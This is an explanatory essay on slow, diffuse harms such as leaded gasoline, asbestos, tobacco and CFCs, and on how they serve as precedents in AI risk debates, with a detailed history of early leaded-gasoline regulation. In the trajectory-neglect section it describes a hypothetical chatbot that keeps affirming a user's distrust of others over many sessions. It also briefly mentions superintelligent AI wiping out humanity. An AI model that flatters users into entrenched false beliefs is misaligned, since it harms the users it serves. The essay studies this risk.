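# Slow, diffuse technological harms as precedents for AI

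## What is a slow, diffuse harm, and why does the choice of precedent matter?

A technology can do its damage in a single night, as a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant did when it exploded in April 1986, or gradually, as leaded gasoline did to children whose blood lead rose over years. The plant's workers knew within hours that something terrible had happened, and instruments in Sweden detected the fallout within two days. A child who grew up beside a busy road in the 1960s absorbed lead from thousands of passing cars without feeling any pain, and if she later did slightly worse at school than she otherwise would have, neither her parents nor her doctor could see the difference.

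The explosion was an acute disaster, meaning a sudden event whose damage is visible at once and easy to trace to its cause. The child's lead exposure is an example of slow, diffuse harm, which builds up over years across many people, with no single event that reveals it. Asbestos, tobacco and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, also caused this kind of harm. People have begun to cite these cases in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Those who worry about AI often reason from nuclear weapons and reactor accidents, and some researchers now argue that this leads them to overlook harms that build up unnoticed.

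### Four features

Slow, diffuse harms can involve latency, small individual doses, many contributors and the lack of an identifiable victim. It helps to consider these four features separately, because each hides the harm in a different way and they do not always occur together.

Latency is the time between exposure to a cause and the appearance of the harm. For asbestos disease it is 10 to 50 years, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's article *Asbestos*, so a worker may retire before falling ill. In Great Britain, annual deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, rose for decades, largely because of exposure before 1980. There are signs of a possible decline only in the latest two years of figures in *Asbestos-related disease statistics in Great Britain, 2026*. Latency hides the damage during exposure and means that harm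 keeps appearing after exposure stops. In the preface to *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency's case studies of hazards that governments were slow to control, the agency's director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, described the results for asbestos and CFCs as "pipelines" of consequences that would last decades and that nobody could shut off.

When each dose is small, a single exposure does too little harm to measure, so testing exposures one at a time misses the problem. The essay *Cognitive Pollution Revisited* gives the standard example of leaded gasoline, which lowered the IQs of a generation of children even though "no single tank of fuel caused a measurable injury."

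A harm has many contributors when no single source supplies enough of it to matter. Small doses alone don't make a harm of this kind, because one smelter can give a whole town small doses, and the residents then know whom to sue. When the source was a country's entire fleet of cars, each driver's share was negligible, and refiners, additive makers and car companies all contributed. Courts that look for a direct and proximate cause have trouble with harms that have many contributors, as *Cognitive Pollution Revisited* notes.

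The lack of an identifiable victim is perhaps the strangest of the four. The total damage can be large even when nobody can tell who suffered it. A child who scores 97 on an intelligence test but would have scored 100 without lead exposure looks like any other child who scores 97. A cancer patient is plainly ill, but lung cancer also strikes people who never smoked, so a doctor can give little more than the odds that smoking caused a particular tumor.

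Real cases have these features to varying degrees. Leaded gasoline, in its effect on children, had all of them. Asbestos disease has an extremely long latency, but many of its victims are easy to identify because mesothelioma is a signature effect, one that rarely has any other cause. Smokers inhale tiny doses of poison over decades, yet most of them could name the brand they smoked. Hundreds of millions of people used CFCs, but a fairly small number of companies made them.

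Acute disasters can also cause slow harms. In 1984 toxic gas leaked from the Union Carbide factory in the Indian city of Bhopal and killed thousands. The literary scholar Rob Nixon uses Bhopal to illustrate what he calls "slow violence" because the pollution will go on affecting the city's inhabitants for decades, according to HVL's *Rob Nixon*, a Norwegian university's summary of his book. Chernobyl's fallout likewise left a small added risk of cancer spread over a very large area. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020), a paper about what it calls creeping crises, separates how fast a crisis begins from how fast it ends, so an event can start suddenly and end slowly. In a creeping crisis both the start and the end are slow, though the paper adds that such a crisis can still produce sudden local outbursts, as climate change does with forest fires.

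### The four technologies

| Technology | What it was for | Entered mass use | What it damaged | By what route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | Preventing engine knock, the uneven burning of fuel that robs an engine of power | 1920s | Children's developing brains; blood pressure and kidneys in adults | Car exhaust settled as dust, which people breathed in and swallowed |
| Asbestos | Resisting heat and strengthening materials such as cement, insulation and brake pads | Late 19th century | The lungs and their lining; also the larynx and ovaries | People inhaled loose fibers at work and in buildings |
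| Cigarettes | Pleasure, and then relief from nicotine craving | Early 20th century, after machines began rolling them in the 1880s | Nearly every organ, the lungs and heart above all | Smokers inhaled the smoke, and so did people near them |
| CFCs | Cooling refrigerators and air conditioners; propelling sprays; making foam | Late 1950s and 1960s | The ozone layer and, through its loss, skin, plants and animals | The gas rose to the upper atmosphere and released chlorine there |

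CFCs differ from the other cases in the table because they harmed people without being breathed or touched. Early refrigerators ran on toxic gases, and in the 1920s several people died when one of them, methyl chloride, leaked. Elkins, in *CFCs and their substitutes in stratospheric ozone depletion*, recounts how Frigidaire, General Motors and Du Pont then looked for something safer, and how Thomas Midgley Jr. of General Motors first made CFCs in 1928. CFCs do not burn or poison anyone, and they react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere. Because they are so stable, they last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Less ozone means that more ultraviolet light reaches the ground. Midgley and his colleagues had solved an acute, visible problem with a substance that passed every test that problem suggested.

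The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates the toll of the other three. Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke, according to WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). WHO's *Asbestos* (2024) estimates that workplace exposure kills more than 200,000 people a year. WHO (2026) attributes 3.5 million cardiovascular deaths a year to lead and estimates that it affects up to 815 million children, one in three worldwide. The lead figures cover all sources, including cookware, cosmetics and spices, so they do not measure the harm from gasoline alone.

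At least two of these four technologies had a memorable event that drew attention to their dangers, although people often say that slow harms have none. In 1924, early in the history of leaded gasoline, several workers died at a New Jersey plant that made the additive. In August 1985, at a meeting in Prague, Pawan Bhartia showed the satellite image that first revealed the size of the ozone hole (Saint Louis Science Center, 2021). The image showed the slow harm itself, whereas the factory deaths came from massive doses over a short time. Anyone who took those deaths as the warning sign would have focused on the safety of factory workers, while the far larger harm was going to come from car exhaust.

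### Exposure, dose and latency

Two terms from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, are useful for describing slow, diffuse harms. Exposure is contact with a possible cause of harm, such as breathing exhaust or working in a room full of asbestos dust. Dose is how much of the substance a person takes in, which depends on how strong the contact is and how long it lasts. Two children on the same polluted street share an exposure, but the one who plays in the dirt by the curb and then puts her fingers in her mouth gets a bigger dose.

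Lead doses add up because the body stores the metal in teeth and bones. WHO's *Lead poisoning* describes how bone lead passes back into a woman's blood during pregnancy and reaches the fetus, so lead she absorbed in childhood can harm a baby she has decades later. WHO knows of no safe concentration in blood, and links concentrations as low as 5 micrograms per deciliter with lower intelligence and learning problems in children.

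A large dose can still have a long latency. Heavier exposure to asbestos tends to bring on asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, sooner, yet a man who spent years spraying asbestos insulation may still have felt well for decades. When doses are low and latency is long, the two usual clues to a cause, a large dose and a quick effect, are both missing. The cause is much harder to identify when someone breathed in fibers in 1965 and developed lung cancer in 2005, having changed jobs, moved house, and perhaps smoked in between, than when someone drinks poison and falls ill within the hour. If the person smoked, the cancer may not be attributable to asbestos or smoking alone, because the two together raise the risk of lung cancer substantially, as WHO notes.

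Some epidemiologists now want to use the same vocabulary for AI. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) borrow air pollution research's distinction between ambient exposure, which everyone in a place shares, and personal exposure, which each individual takes in. Personal exposure to AI is direct use, such as asking a chatbot for medical advice. Ambient exposure reaches people who have never opened a chatbot, because an algorithm may still rank their news or decide their insurance claims. Dose is then something like intensity of use multiplied by years of reliance.

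They acknowledge that the comparison with lead is imperfect. Lead has no beneficial dose, whereas AI can help people as well as harm them, and moderate use might do good even if heavy use does damage. AI also changes over time. Lead was chemically the same in 1970 as in 1930, but a chatbot updated between two measurements is arguably a different exposure, so a researcher who follows its users for ten years will have trouble saying what they were exposed to.

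### What a precedent does in an argument

A precedent is a past case that people use to predict how a new technology will turn out, or to decide how to handle it. AI has little history of its own, so comparisons are hard to avoid. The Institute for Law & AI's review *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, electricity, a weapon and a pollutant.

Three risks from AI are more like lead and asbestos than like a reactor accident. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation step by step. Epistemic erosion is a gradual decline in people's ability, individually or collectively, to form accurate beliefs and sound judgments. Entrenchment occurs when skills, institutions and markets have adapted to a technology so thoroughly that giving it up is very difficult. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of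 AI Existential Risk*, would class all three as accumulative rather than decisive risks, at least if they went far enough.

Whether someone finds these risks plausible depends in part on the case they have in mind. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, argue that analogies affect which historical lessons seem relevant and which harms people treat as foreseeable. Someone thinking of Chernobyl will expect a sudden disaster, while someone thinking of lead exposure will expect a population to end up slightly worse off than it would have been, without anyone being quite sure why.

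The precedent also affects which institutions people want to copy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Proposals include an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency and controls on advanced computer chips modelled on those for uranium and plutonium. Such controls make sense when a dangerous project needs a scarce material that somebody can guard, but they help less when the harm comes from ordinary sales to ordinary customers. The history of tobacco and lead suggests more routine tools, such as taxes, advertising bans, product standards and regular surveys that test people's blood. CFCs fall somewhere in between, because governments could deal directly with the few companies that made them.

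The choice of precedent also affects what evidence people wait for. Someone who expects an AI Chernobyl looks for accidents and near misses, and takes a quiet year as good news. Someone who expects harm like that of lead is not reassured by a quiet year and wants to know whether averages have moved, for example whether people who have relied on AI for five years have worse judgment than they otherwise would. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that a dangerous answer from a chatbot leaves a record that a reviewer can inspect, while a slow shift in a user's confidence or reliance may leave none. They warn that finding no bad answers in a sample of a system's outputs does not show that the system is safe for sustained use. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) contains a similar warning about emotional harms that develop over many exchanges,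 where a reviewer may have no single reply to flag.

The choice of precedent matters, but its effect is easy to overstate. In a 2011 experiment that the Institute for Law & AI describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to favor tougher policing, and people who read about it as a "virus" were more likely to favor public-health measures, but a majority in both groups still favored law and order. A precedent can also be useful when it is a poor match. Hatz finds that the nuclear case helps researchers even where AI differs from it, because it gives them concepts for thinking about rivalry between states and examples of agreements that failed. And if AI can also cause sudden catastrophes, people who want to prevent them have good reason to study past ones.

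Comparing AI to lead has its own dangers. "AI is like leaded gasoline" might mean that the doses are small, that the damage takes decades to appear, or that the industry hid what it knew, and each calls for a different response. Qadri and colleagues make this complaint about historical analogies for AI in general, arguing that people rarely specify which property they are comparing and so end up regulating the wrong one. The lead comparison is also harder to refute than the nuclear one. By definition, no event reveals a slow harm, so someone convinced that AI is causing one can explain away any lack of evidence by saying it is too early to tell. Li and colleagues respond that anyone who alleges an accumulating harm has to name the bad outcome in advance and then test whether AI use causes it.

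## Are slow harms cited less often than disasters in debates about AI?

Slow harms are probably cited less often than disasters, but the evidence is indirect. Three surveys of the comparisons and cases people use in arguments about technology all include nuclear technology, while leaded gasoline, asbestos and tobacco are almost absent. However, none of the surveys was designed to compare how often slow and sudden harms are cited, and quite a few writers have compared AI to a slow poison.

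People who complain that slow harms are neglected claim both that writers on AI cite Chernobyl or the atomic bomb more often than leaded gasoline and that these writers should cite leaded gasoline more than they do. A good count of citations could settle the first claim, but the second also depends on what kind of harm AI is likely to do.

### Three surveys

The best evidence that sudden catastrophes dominate debates about AI is Hatz's review of works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two databases of scholarly literature, a preprint archive and the open web for English-language texts that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control," "nonproliferation" and "IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency). The review included works that focused on AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, but excluded those that mentioned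 the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory. Forty-three works met these criteria.

The 43 works Hatz found are a lot of scholarship on one precedent, but the search covered only nuclear terms. A search for "asbestos," "tobacco" and "leaded gasoline" might find fewer works or more, so Hatz's total doesn't show whether slow harms are cited less often.

Many of the 43 works are not about disasters, either. Some cover the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when a few physicists tried to keep their findings secret. Others cover the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, or treaties and inspections. Only the works on domestic regulation are mainly about keeping reactors and other hazardous systems from failing. Nuclear technology can also do slow, diffuse harm, as Chernobyl's fallout did, but none of the four problem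 areas Hatz sorts the works into centers on it.

Hatz's one comparative judgment, based on two other reviews of AI governance proposals, is that nuclear models "appear dominant", especially in proposals about global catastrophes and international security. The same literature also borrows from aviation, finance and drug regulation, and from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Climate change is a slow, diffuse harm, so at least one such harm has a regular place in the debate, though mainly as the source of a model institution. Hatz also notes that the European Union's AI Act draws on other frameworks, such as product-safety law.

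The Institute for Law & AI's atlas is broader, with 55 analogies. Nuclear weapons are an example of its "critical strategic asset" frame, but none of the 55 frames is lead, asbestos, tobacco or CFCs. Two frames draw on pollution. "Environmental pollutant" is literal and refers to the energy used in AI training and the damage along AI's supply chain. "Societal pollutant" compares AI to a toxin that makes online information less reliable, which is close to epistemic erosion. The text does mention asbestos, as an analogy that influenced early debates about nanotechnology.

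The omission is easy to overstate, because the atlas is openly incomplete and most of its entries are kinds of thing, such as a brain, a tool or a judge, rather than historical episodes. It does not include a reactor accident either. Several entries also describe slow harms without a historical case. One presents AI as a usurper of human decision-making, which draws attention to a gradual surrender of choice. People who think about AI this way seem to have the idea of a slow harm already, but may lack a stock example.

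AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of historical events that activists used to argue that a technology was dangerous. Its twelve entries are three nuclear accidents, three medical experiments on people, two cases each for fossil fuels and genetically modified organisms, and one each for virus research and CFCs. CFCs are included because of the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985. The list does not include lead, asbestos or tobacco.

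A list of events will include few harms that no event revealed, so the omission follows largely from the definition. The list is more useful as evidence of how people notice slow harms. Researchers in the Tuskegee study withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis for decades, but the list dates the study to 1972, when the public found out. Climate change appears on the list through extreme weather.

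The entries also show that attention is only loosely related to damage. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did too little harm to measure, yet nobody began building a new nuclear plant in the United States for decades afterward. The industry had already canceled many plants before the accident. Cloning Dolly the sheep hurt no one, but opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries from 1996 to 1999, which AI Impacts links to both Dolly and mad cow disease.

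To measure this directly, researchers would sample writing about AI risk without regard to whether it cites precedents. They would then record each past case cited, whether the harm was sudden or slow, and what the writer used the case to show. The writer's purpose matters because people often cite a slow harm for reasons unrelated to its slowness.

### Who has compared AI to a slow poison?

The comparison of AI to asbestos goes back at least to 2019, when Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, made it at a medical conference. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* (2019), Zittrain meant that AI turns out to be everywhere although nobody explicitly installed it, and that it may have latent bad effects that people regret once it is too hard to remove. Zittrain repeated the comparison in November 2020, this time about badly done AI in health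 care. The Berkman Klein Center reports that the examples were software that mistook a slightly altered picture of a cat for guacamole and facial-recognition programs with gender and skin-type biases. These examples fit the asbestos comparison less well than the 2019 remark does, because a good test can quickly expose such hidden faults.

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (Bogen, 2026) gives the most developed version of this comparison. Forever chemicals, or PFAS, are long-lasting synthetic compounds that manufacturers put into raincoats and food packaging before the public knew they were harmful. Bogen expects some harms from AI to build up at low doses in the same way, with nobody able to say which individuals they affected. She suggests the comparison is uncommon because people in AI policy who talk about chemical risk mostly mean that AI might help somebody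 make a weapon. In her view, people who choose an analogy for AI are also taking a position on who should govern it, and her own choice favors methods from the regulation of chemicals and radiation.

Greg Wilson, who writes about software engineering, makes a similar argument in *Cognitive Pollution Revisited* (2026). Engineers learn to think of harm as "rare, dramatic, and attributable," like a boiler that explodes because of a faulty valve, but Wilson thinks pollution is a better model for the most serious damage industry does. Most of the essay is about social media, though, and AI appears mainly as the latest item in a series.

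Andrew Miller found the nuclear comparison so obvious that it was boring, and used three products of industrial chemistry instead. His *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (Changing Lanes, 2024) compares AI that is only good as a weapon to mustard gas, AI that is equally good as a tool or a weapon to dynamite, and useful AI that does unintended harm to leaded gasoline. One of his examples of the third kind, an AI companion that further isolates lonely people, could well be a slow, diffuse harm. Another is Amazon's résumé-screening software, which marked down women. Amazon discovered that bias by looking at what the software did, whereas nobody could have discovered the harm of leaded gasoline by looking at a tank of fuel. Miller credits John Wentworth with an earlier comparison between AI and leaded gasoline.

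Tobacco comes up often, but mainly as an example of how companies behave. Wilson and Bogen both mention the industry's campaign to spread doubt about the evidence on smoking. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI companies have reversed that strategy. Cigarette makers asked for more research into present harms, whereas AI executives emphasize future catastrophes to make present harms look small. Kayser-Bril notes that official documents on AI from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks. By September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating a warning about existential risk that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed.

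If that is right, it would explain some of the neglect, but the evidence of a motive is mostly the timing. Kayser-Bril also concedes that politicians and journalists probably found the existential story easier to relate to than statistical biases. That would have had much the same effect without any strategy. Present harms are often fast, and a deepfake can harm a particular person within hours, so more attention to present harms would not necessarily mean more attention to slow, diffuse ones.

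Asbestos can also be cited as an example of corporate conduct. *AI and Asbestos* (Bjarnason, 2024) takes a typical passage in which someone in the technology industry reports a few promising uses for AI and replaces "AI" with "asbestos." Companies that fought asbestos bans also emphasized benefits, such as cheaper car parts, and Bjarnason argues that finding good uses for a product does nothing to prevent its harms. This argument does not depend on the harms being slow.

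Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite leaded gasoline in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), even though they argue that a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity and that its makers would get only one attempt at making it safe. According to The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), the book places leaded gasoline beside Chernobyl among the catastrophic risks that people minimized and ignored. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, notes that the same chapter uses the Titanic. India's World's review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts the book's story of Thomas Midgley, who took a vacation to recover from lead poisoning and then went back to promoting leaded gasoline as safe. Yudkowsky and Soares use the lead story to show clever people deceiving themselves, and its slowness plays no part. If anything, the slowness weakens the comparison,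 because leaded gasoline left people decades to change course, and they argue that superintelligence would leave none.

Most of these comparisons come from blogs, newsletters and talks, whereas the works in Hatz's review are journal articles, preprints and policy reports. Parikh and colleagues' paper on the epidemiology of AI is one exception. Still, someone who reads only the policy literature will probably encounter the nuclear precedent many times before asbestos or lead.

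### Trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues, writing in October 2026, propose that slow harms get too little attention because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. They call this trajectory neglect, "the underestimation of harms that depend on histories of AI use or deployment." In their example, a person keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the chatbot keeps endorsing the same account, and the person may find it harder and harder to consider any other. Li and colleagues do not claim to have observed such a case.

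Three reasons have been given for the neglect of slow harms: salience, attribution and measurement. A gradual loss of judgment is harder to picture than a nuclear exchange, so it draws less notice. Attribution is difficult because people bring their own troubles to a chatbot. If someone becomes more isolated while using one, the chatbot may have caused the isolation, the isolation may have led the person to the chatbot, or both. Measurement is difficult because researchers have to choose an outcome, a period, a baseline and a size of change that counts as meaningful. An average can also hide a group that is doing badly, and a search through many groups can easily produce false alarms.

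Of salience, attribution and measurement, only salience would lead people to overlook a slow harm they could otherwise have detected. Attribution and measurement would cause trouble even for researchers who had spent years thinking only about lead and asbestos. Li and colleagues describe how the three problems combine inside an organization. Engineers can reproduce a well-documented failure and assign a team to fix it, but a concern that takes years to observe has no obvious place in that routine. Li and colleagues argue that this difficulty should prompt people to design a suitable study rather than lower the concern's priority.

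Li and colleagues' thesis is plausible, but it is weak evidence that slow harms are neglected. Their position paper assumes that prominent safety discussions emphasize catastrophes and does not count anything to check this. They also do not say that accumulating harms deserve more attention than existential threats. Their precedent is social media, where the damage is harder to establish than for lead. One study they cite found that the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest.

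### Deaths and airtime

Salience is the easiest of the three reasons to measure, and economists have measured it for natural disasters. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, took 5,212 disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002 and checked which ones got a story on the main American television networks' evening news. They then estimated how the chance of coverage depended on the type of disaster and the number of people it killed, allowing for the country, the year, the month and the number of people affected. In simplified form, their model is:

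chance of coverage = a + b × ln(deaths) + other factors

The published results imply that a food shortage must kill about 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. Two types of disaster are equally likely to be covered when the second kills e^((a₁ − a₂)/b) times as many people as the first, where a depends on the type of disaster and b is the effect of the logarithm of the death toll. Volcanoes have an a of 0.64 and food shortages an a of 0, and the published results imply that b is about 0.06, so the ratio is about e^10.6.

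| Type of disaster | Share that got television coverage | Deaths needed to match the coverage of one volcano death |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Fire | 14% | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The ranking of disaster types is more reliable than the exact numbers. The sample contains only 38 food shortages, and raising the estimate for them by one standard error would cut the ratio from about 39,000 to about 7,500. The paper's introduction also gives the figure of 40,000 for droughts, but the detailed results give 2,395 for droughts and the larger number for food shortages. The method probably undercounts coverage of slow disasters to some extent, because a story counted only if it aired between two days before and forty days after the disaster's recorded date.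 A famine has no obvious date, so the networks may have covered some famines outside that period.

A later study, Fetzer and Garg (2025), found a similar pattern in a different kind of data, 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. According to the University of Warwick, an earthquake raised the volume of articles about the affected country by 7.4%, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures brought no systematic increase. Floods are often sudden, so speed cannot be the only factor. Dramatic pictures also seem to matter. The University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026) lists them among the things that bring foreign coverage, along with a high death toll and strong personal ties between countries.

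This research concerns natural disasters and news editors, so it provides little direct evidence about what AI researchers choose to cite. It does show that attention can be far out of proportion to the number of deaths, and that slow disasters tend to get less attention than their death tolls would suggest.

News coverage also affected American disaster relief. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster during the Olympics, when the networks had less time for other news, needed three times as many deaths as one at another time to have the same chance of relief. Yet droughts received relief more often than volcanic disasters, in 30% of cases against 27%, despite getting far less airtime. Droughts in the sample killed more than 18,000 people on average, and the American ambassador in the affected country, who could learn about a drought without television, normally decided whether to declare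 a disaster.

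## Why did leaded gasoline stay on sale after its dangers were known?

Neglect by the press can't explain why leaded gasoline stayed on sale for so long. In October 1924 it made front pages around the world because the concentrated additive had driven workers at a New Jersey plant violently insane. The makers suspended sales the next spring, and leading medical scientists then studied the fuel at public expense. In 1926 they found no good grounds for a ban. From 1930 to 1976 about 90 percent of American gasoline contained lead, according to *Ethyl*, Kovarik's (2005) history of the additive. The recognition lag, meaning the years between the first credible warning and the first effective measure, was about half a century.

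### The cheap additive

On December 9, 1921, Thomas Midgley Jr. found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline stopped engine knock. His boss at General Motors, Charles Kettering, had been looking for such an additive since 1916. Knock kept carmakers from building higher-compression engines, which would have gone further on each gallon. Kettering called the product "ethyl," leaving "lead" out of the name.

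Alcohol and benzene also stopped engine knock. Two months earlier, Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on gasoline mixed with 30 percent alcohol and told the engineers that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages," according to Type Investigations, an investigative-journalism organization. But a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon of gasoline, while alcohol had to make up 10 to 20 percent of the fuel. In 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded gasoline could take a fifth of the market and earn about $36 million a year.

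Warnings about leaded gasoline came before its first sale. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist, wrote to the U.S. Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would hang near the ground on busy streets, as Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985). An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. That is sensible advice about a fast-acting poison, but lead builds up in the body, so ordinary use may show no harm for a very long time.

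The director recommended relying on the industry for data, but the industry had none. When Surgeon General Hugh Cumming asked DuPont about the risk to the public, Midgley replied that "no actual experimental data has been taken." Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923.

General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. The first contract left the bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and by late summer 1924 Ethyl had won the right to approve anything the bureau wrote. The bureau's staff avoided the word "lead" in letters in case the letters leaked.

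### The deaths at Bayway

Standard Oil made the additive in one part of its Bayway refinery in New Jersey. Of the 49 people who worked in that part, five died in the last week of October 1924 and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms, according to Rosner and Markowitz. One supervisor suggested the men had gone insane from overwork. Midgley told reporters that workers had ignored instructions, and poured the fluid over his own hands to try to show it was harmless. Reporters soon learned of earlier deaths at two other plants.

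New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded gasoline. The Bureau of Mines released the results of its animal tests the day after the fifth death, and called the danger from lead in the streets "seemingly remote." Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate.

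The workers' deaths forced a pause after two years of private warnings had failed to. But the workers had handled nearly pure tetraethyl lead, and the companies could answer that gasoline contained less than one part per thousand. Kovarik reports in *The Ethyl conflict & the media* that Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and the loudest critic, had at first thought the public would breathe undiluted tetraethyl lead.

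Henderson's second warning was a much better prediction. In an April 1925 speech, which *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* reprints in part, he said that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded fuel would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens to the situation."

### One day in Washington

Ethyl stopped selling the additive on May 5, 1925, after drivers had bought about 300 million gallons of leaded gasoline. On May 20 Cumming gathered roughly a hundred scientists, officials, company representatives and labor advocates in Washington. He could only ask for their advice, because no federal law let him regulate the fuel. Henderson pointed out that if gasoline had been a food, the government would have had full power over it.

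Speakers at the meeting discussed exhaust as well as factory poisoning, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925). Most thought that companies could make the factories reasonably safe, and several called exhaust the larger problem. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American gasoline contained the additive, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year. Hamilton asked how anyone could control the whole country the way a manager controls a factory. This record doesn't quite support a common account that the accident narrowed the question to factory poisoning and left exhaust unexamined.

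Henderson estimated how much lead a man would inhale from New York street air. The air contained about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000, so a man who breathed 4,500 liters of it in ten hours would inhale about 0.45 liters of the gas. If all the lead left the engine, each liter of carbon monoxide would come with a little over a milligram of lead, so he would inhale about half a milligram of lead a day. One authority of the time considered one milligram a day almost certain to cause poisoning.

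Haven Emerson, a professor of public health at Columbia, came closest to describing a slow, diffuse harm. He said the task was to distinguish "between health and something a little less than good health." Doctors had no test for that difference. The deaths, and doctors' long experience with lead poisoning in painters and typesetters, made people look for poisoning that a doctor could recognize.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether opponents had to prove the additive harmful or supporters had to prove it safe. Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl, called it an "apparent gift of God" and said that only proof of harm, not fear of it, should stop its use. Aub wanted proof first that the lead was not poisonous. Hamilton cited a precedent from the First World War, when British aircraft makers used a toxic varnish that killed 12 workers. The government had its chemists find a substitute even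 though it badly needed planes.

The industry replied that lead had no substitute. Midgley had told chemists in April that it was the only material known to do the job. Yet Howard told the conference that benzene blends had made up 70 percent of the gasoline sold in Baltimore in 1923. Howard meant this as reassurance, because benzene is also a cumulative poison and nobody had heard of trouble there. When the chairman turned to an official from Baltimore's health department, the official said the department had not investigated it.

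Emerson and New York State's health commissioner drafted a resolution asking for sales to stop until a committee had reported. Howard objected "most strenuously." The version that passed set up a committee of seven experts and called for public funding. It merely praised Ethyl's decision to suspend sales temporarily, and nobody had to show that the fuel was safe before sales resumed.

### 252 men

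The committee had seven months for its study. Its researchers examined 252 men in Ohio, where some drivers had used leaded gasoline since 1923 and still had supplies. They tested for lead in feces, for the speckled red blood cells that lead produces, and for weakness in the forearm. The examiners did not know which men had used leaded fuel. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) reports the main results.

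| Men examined | Number | Lead in their feces |
|---|---|---|
| City employees who drove on ordinary gasoline | 36 | Small amounts |
| Utility employees who drove on leaded gasoline | 77 | Practically the same as in the city drivers |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary gasoline | 21 | Slightly more than in the drivers |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded gasoline | 57 | More again; 15% of the men exceeded 0.3 milligrams per gram of ash |
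| Workers in two plants full of lead dust | 61 | Over 80% exceeded 0.3 milligrams per gram of ash |

The researchers found no definite case of lead poisoning from leaded gasoline, and the committee saw "no good grounds" for prohibiting it.

The committee examined the effects of exhaust on 77 utility drivers, who breathed it for much of the working day. But it looked only for signs of the disease that lead workers got, and only in adult men with about two years of exposure, not in children. The sample was also too small to rule out a fairly common illness. Even if none of the 77 drivers was ill, the true rate could have been as high as about 4 percent, by the usual statistical limit for zero cases in a group of that size.

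To judge how much lead would reach the wider public, the committee had an estimate from Ethyl's own laboratory that 70 percent of the lead stayed in the engine. Kovarik argues that this was an obvious error, because an engine can store lead only until deposits have built up. The Public Health Service then proposed rules for the states on manufacturing, mixing, selling and garages. The only one that dealt with exhaust in the streets was a limit on the amount of lead in the fuel.

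### Kehoe's position

For the next four decades, most research on lead came from Robert Kehoe, a physician who was both a professor at the University of Cincinnati and Ethyl's medical director. Kovarik divides Kehoe's position into four claims: that absorbing lead is natural, since people have always taken it in with food and water; that the body copes by excreting about as much as it takes in; that lead does no harm below some threshold; and that the public was far below that threshold.

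Kehoe set the threshold by having volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years while he watched for symptoms. He settled on 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood for adults and 60 for children, levels below which a doctor would find nothing wrong.

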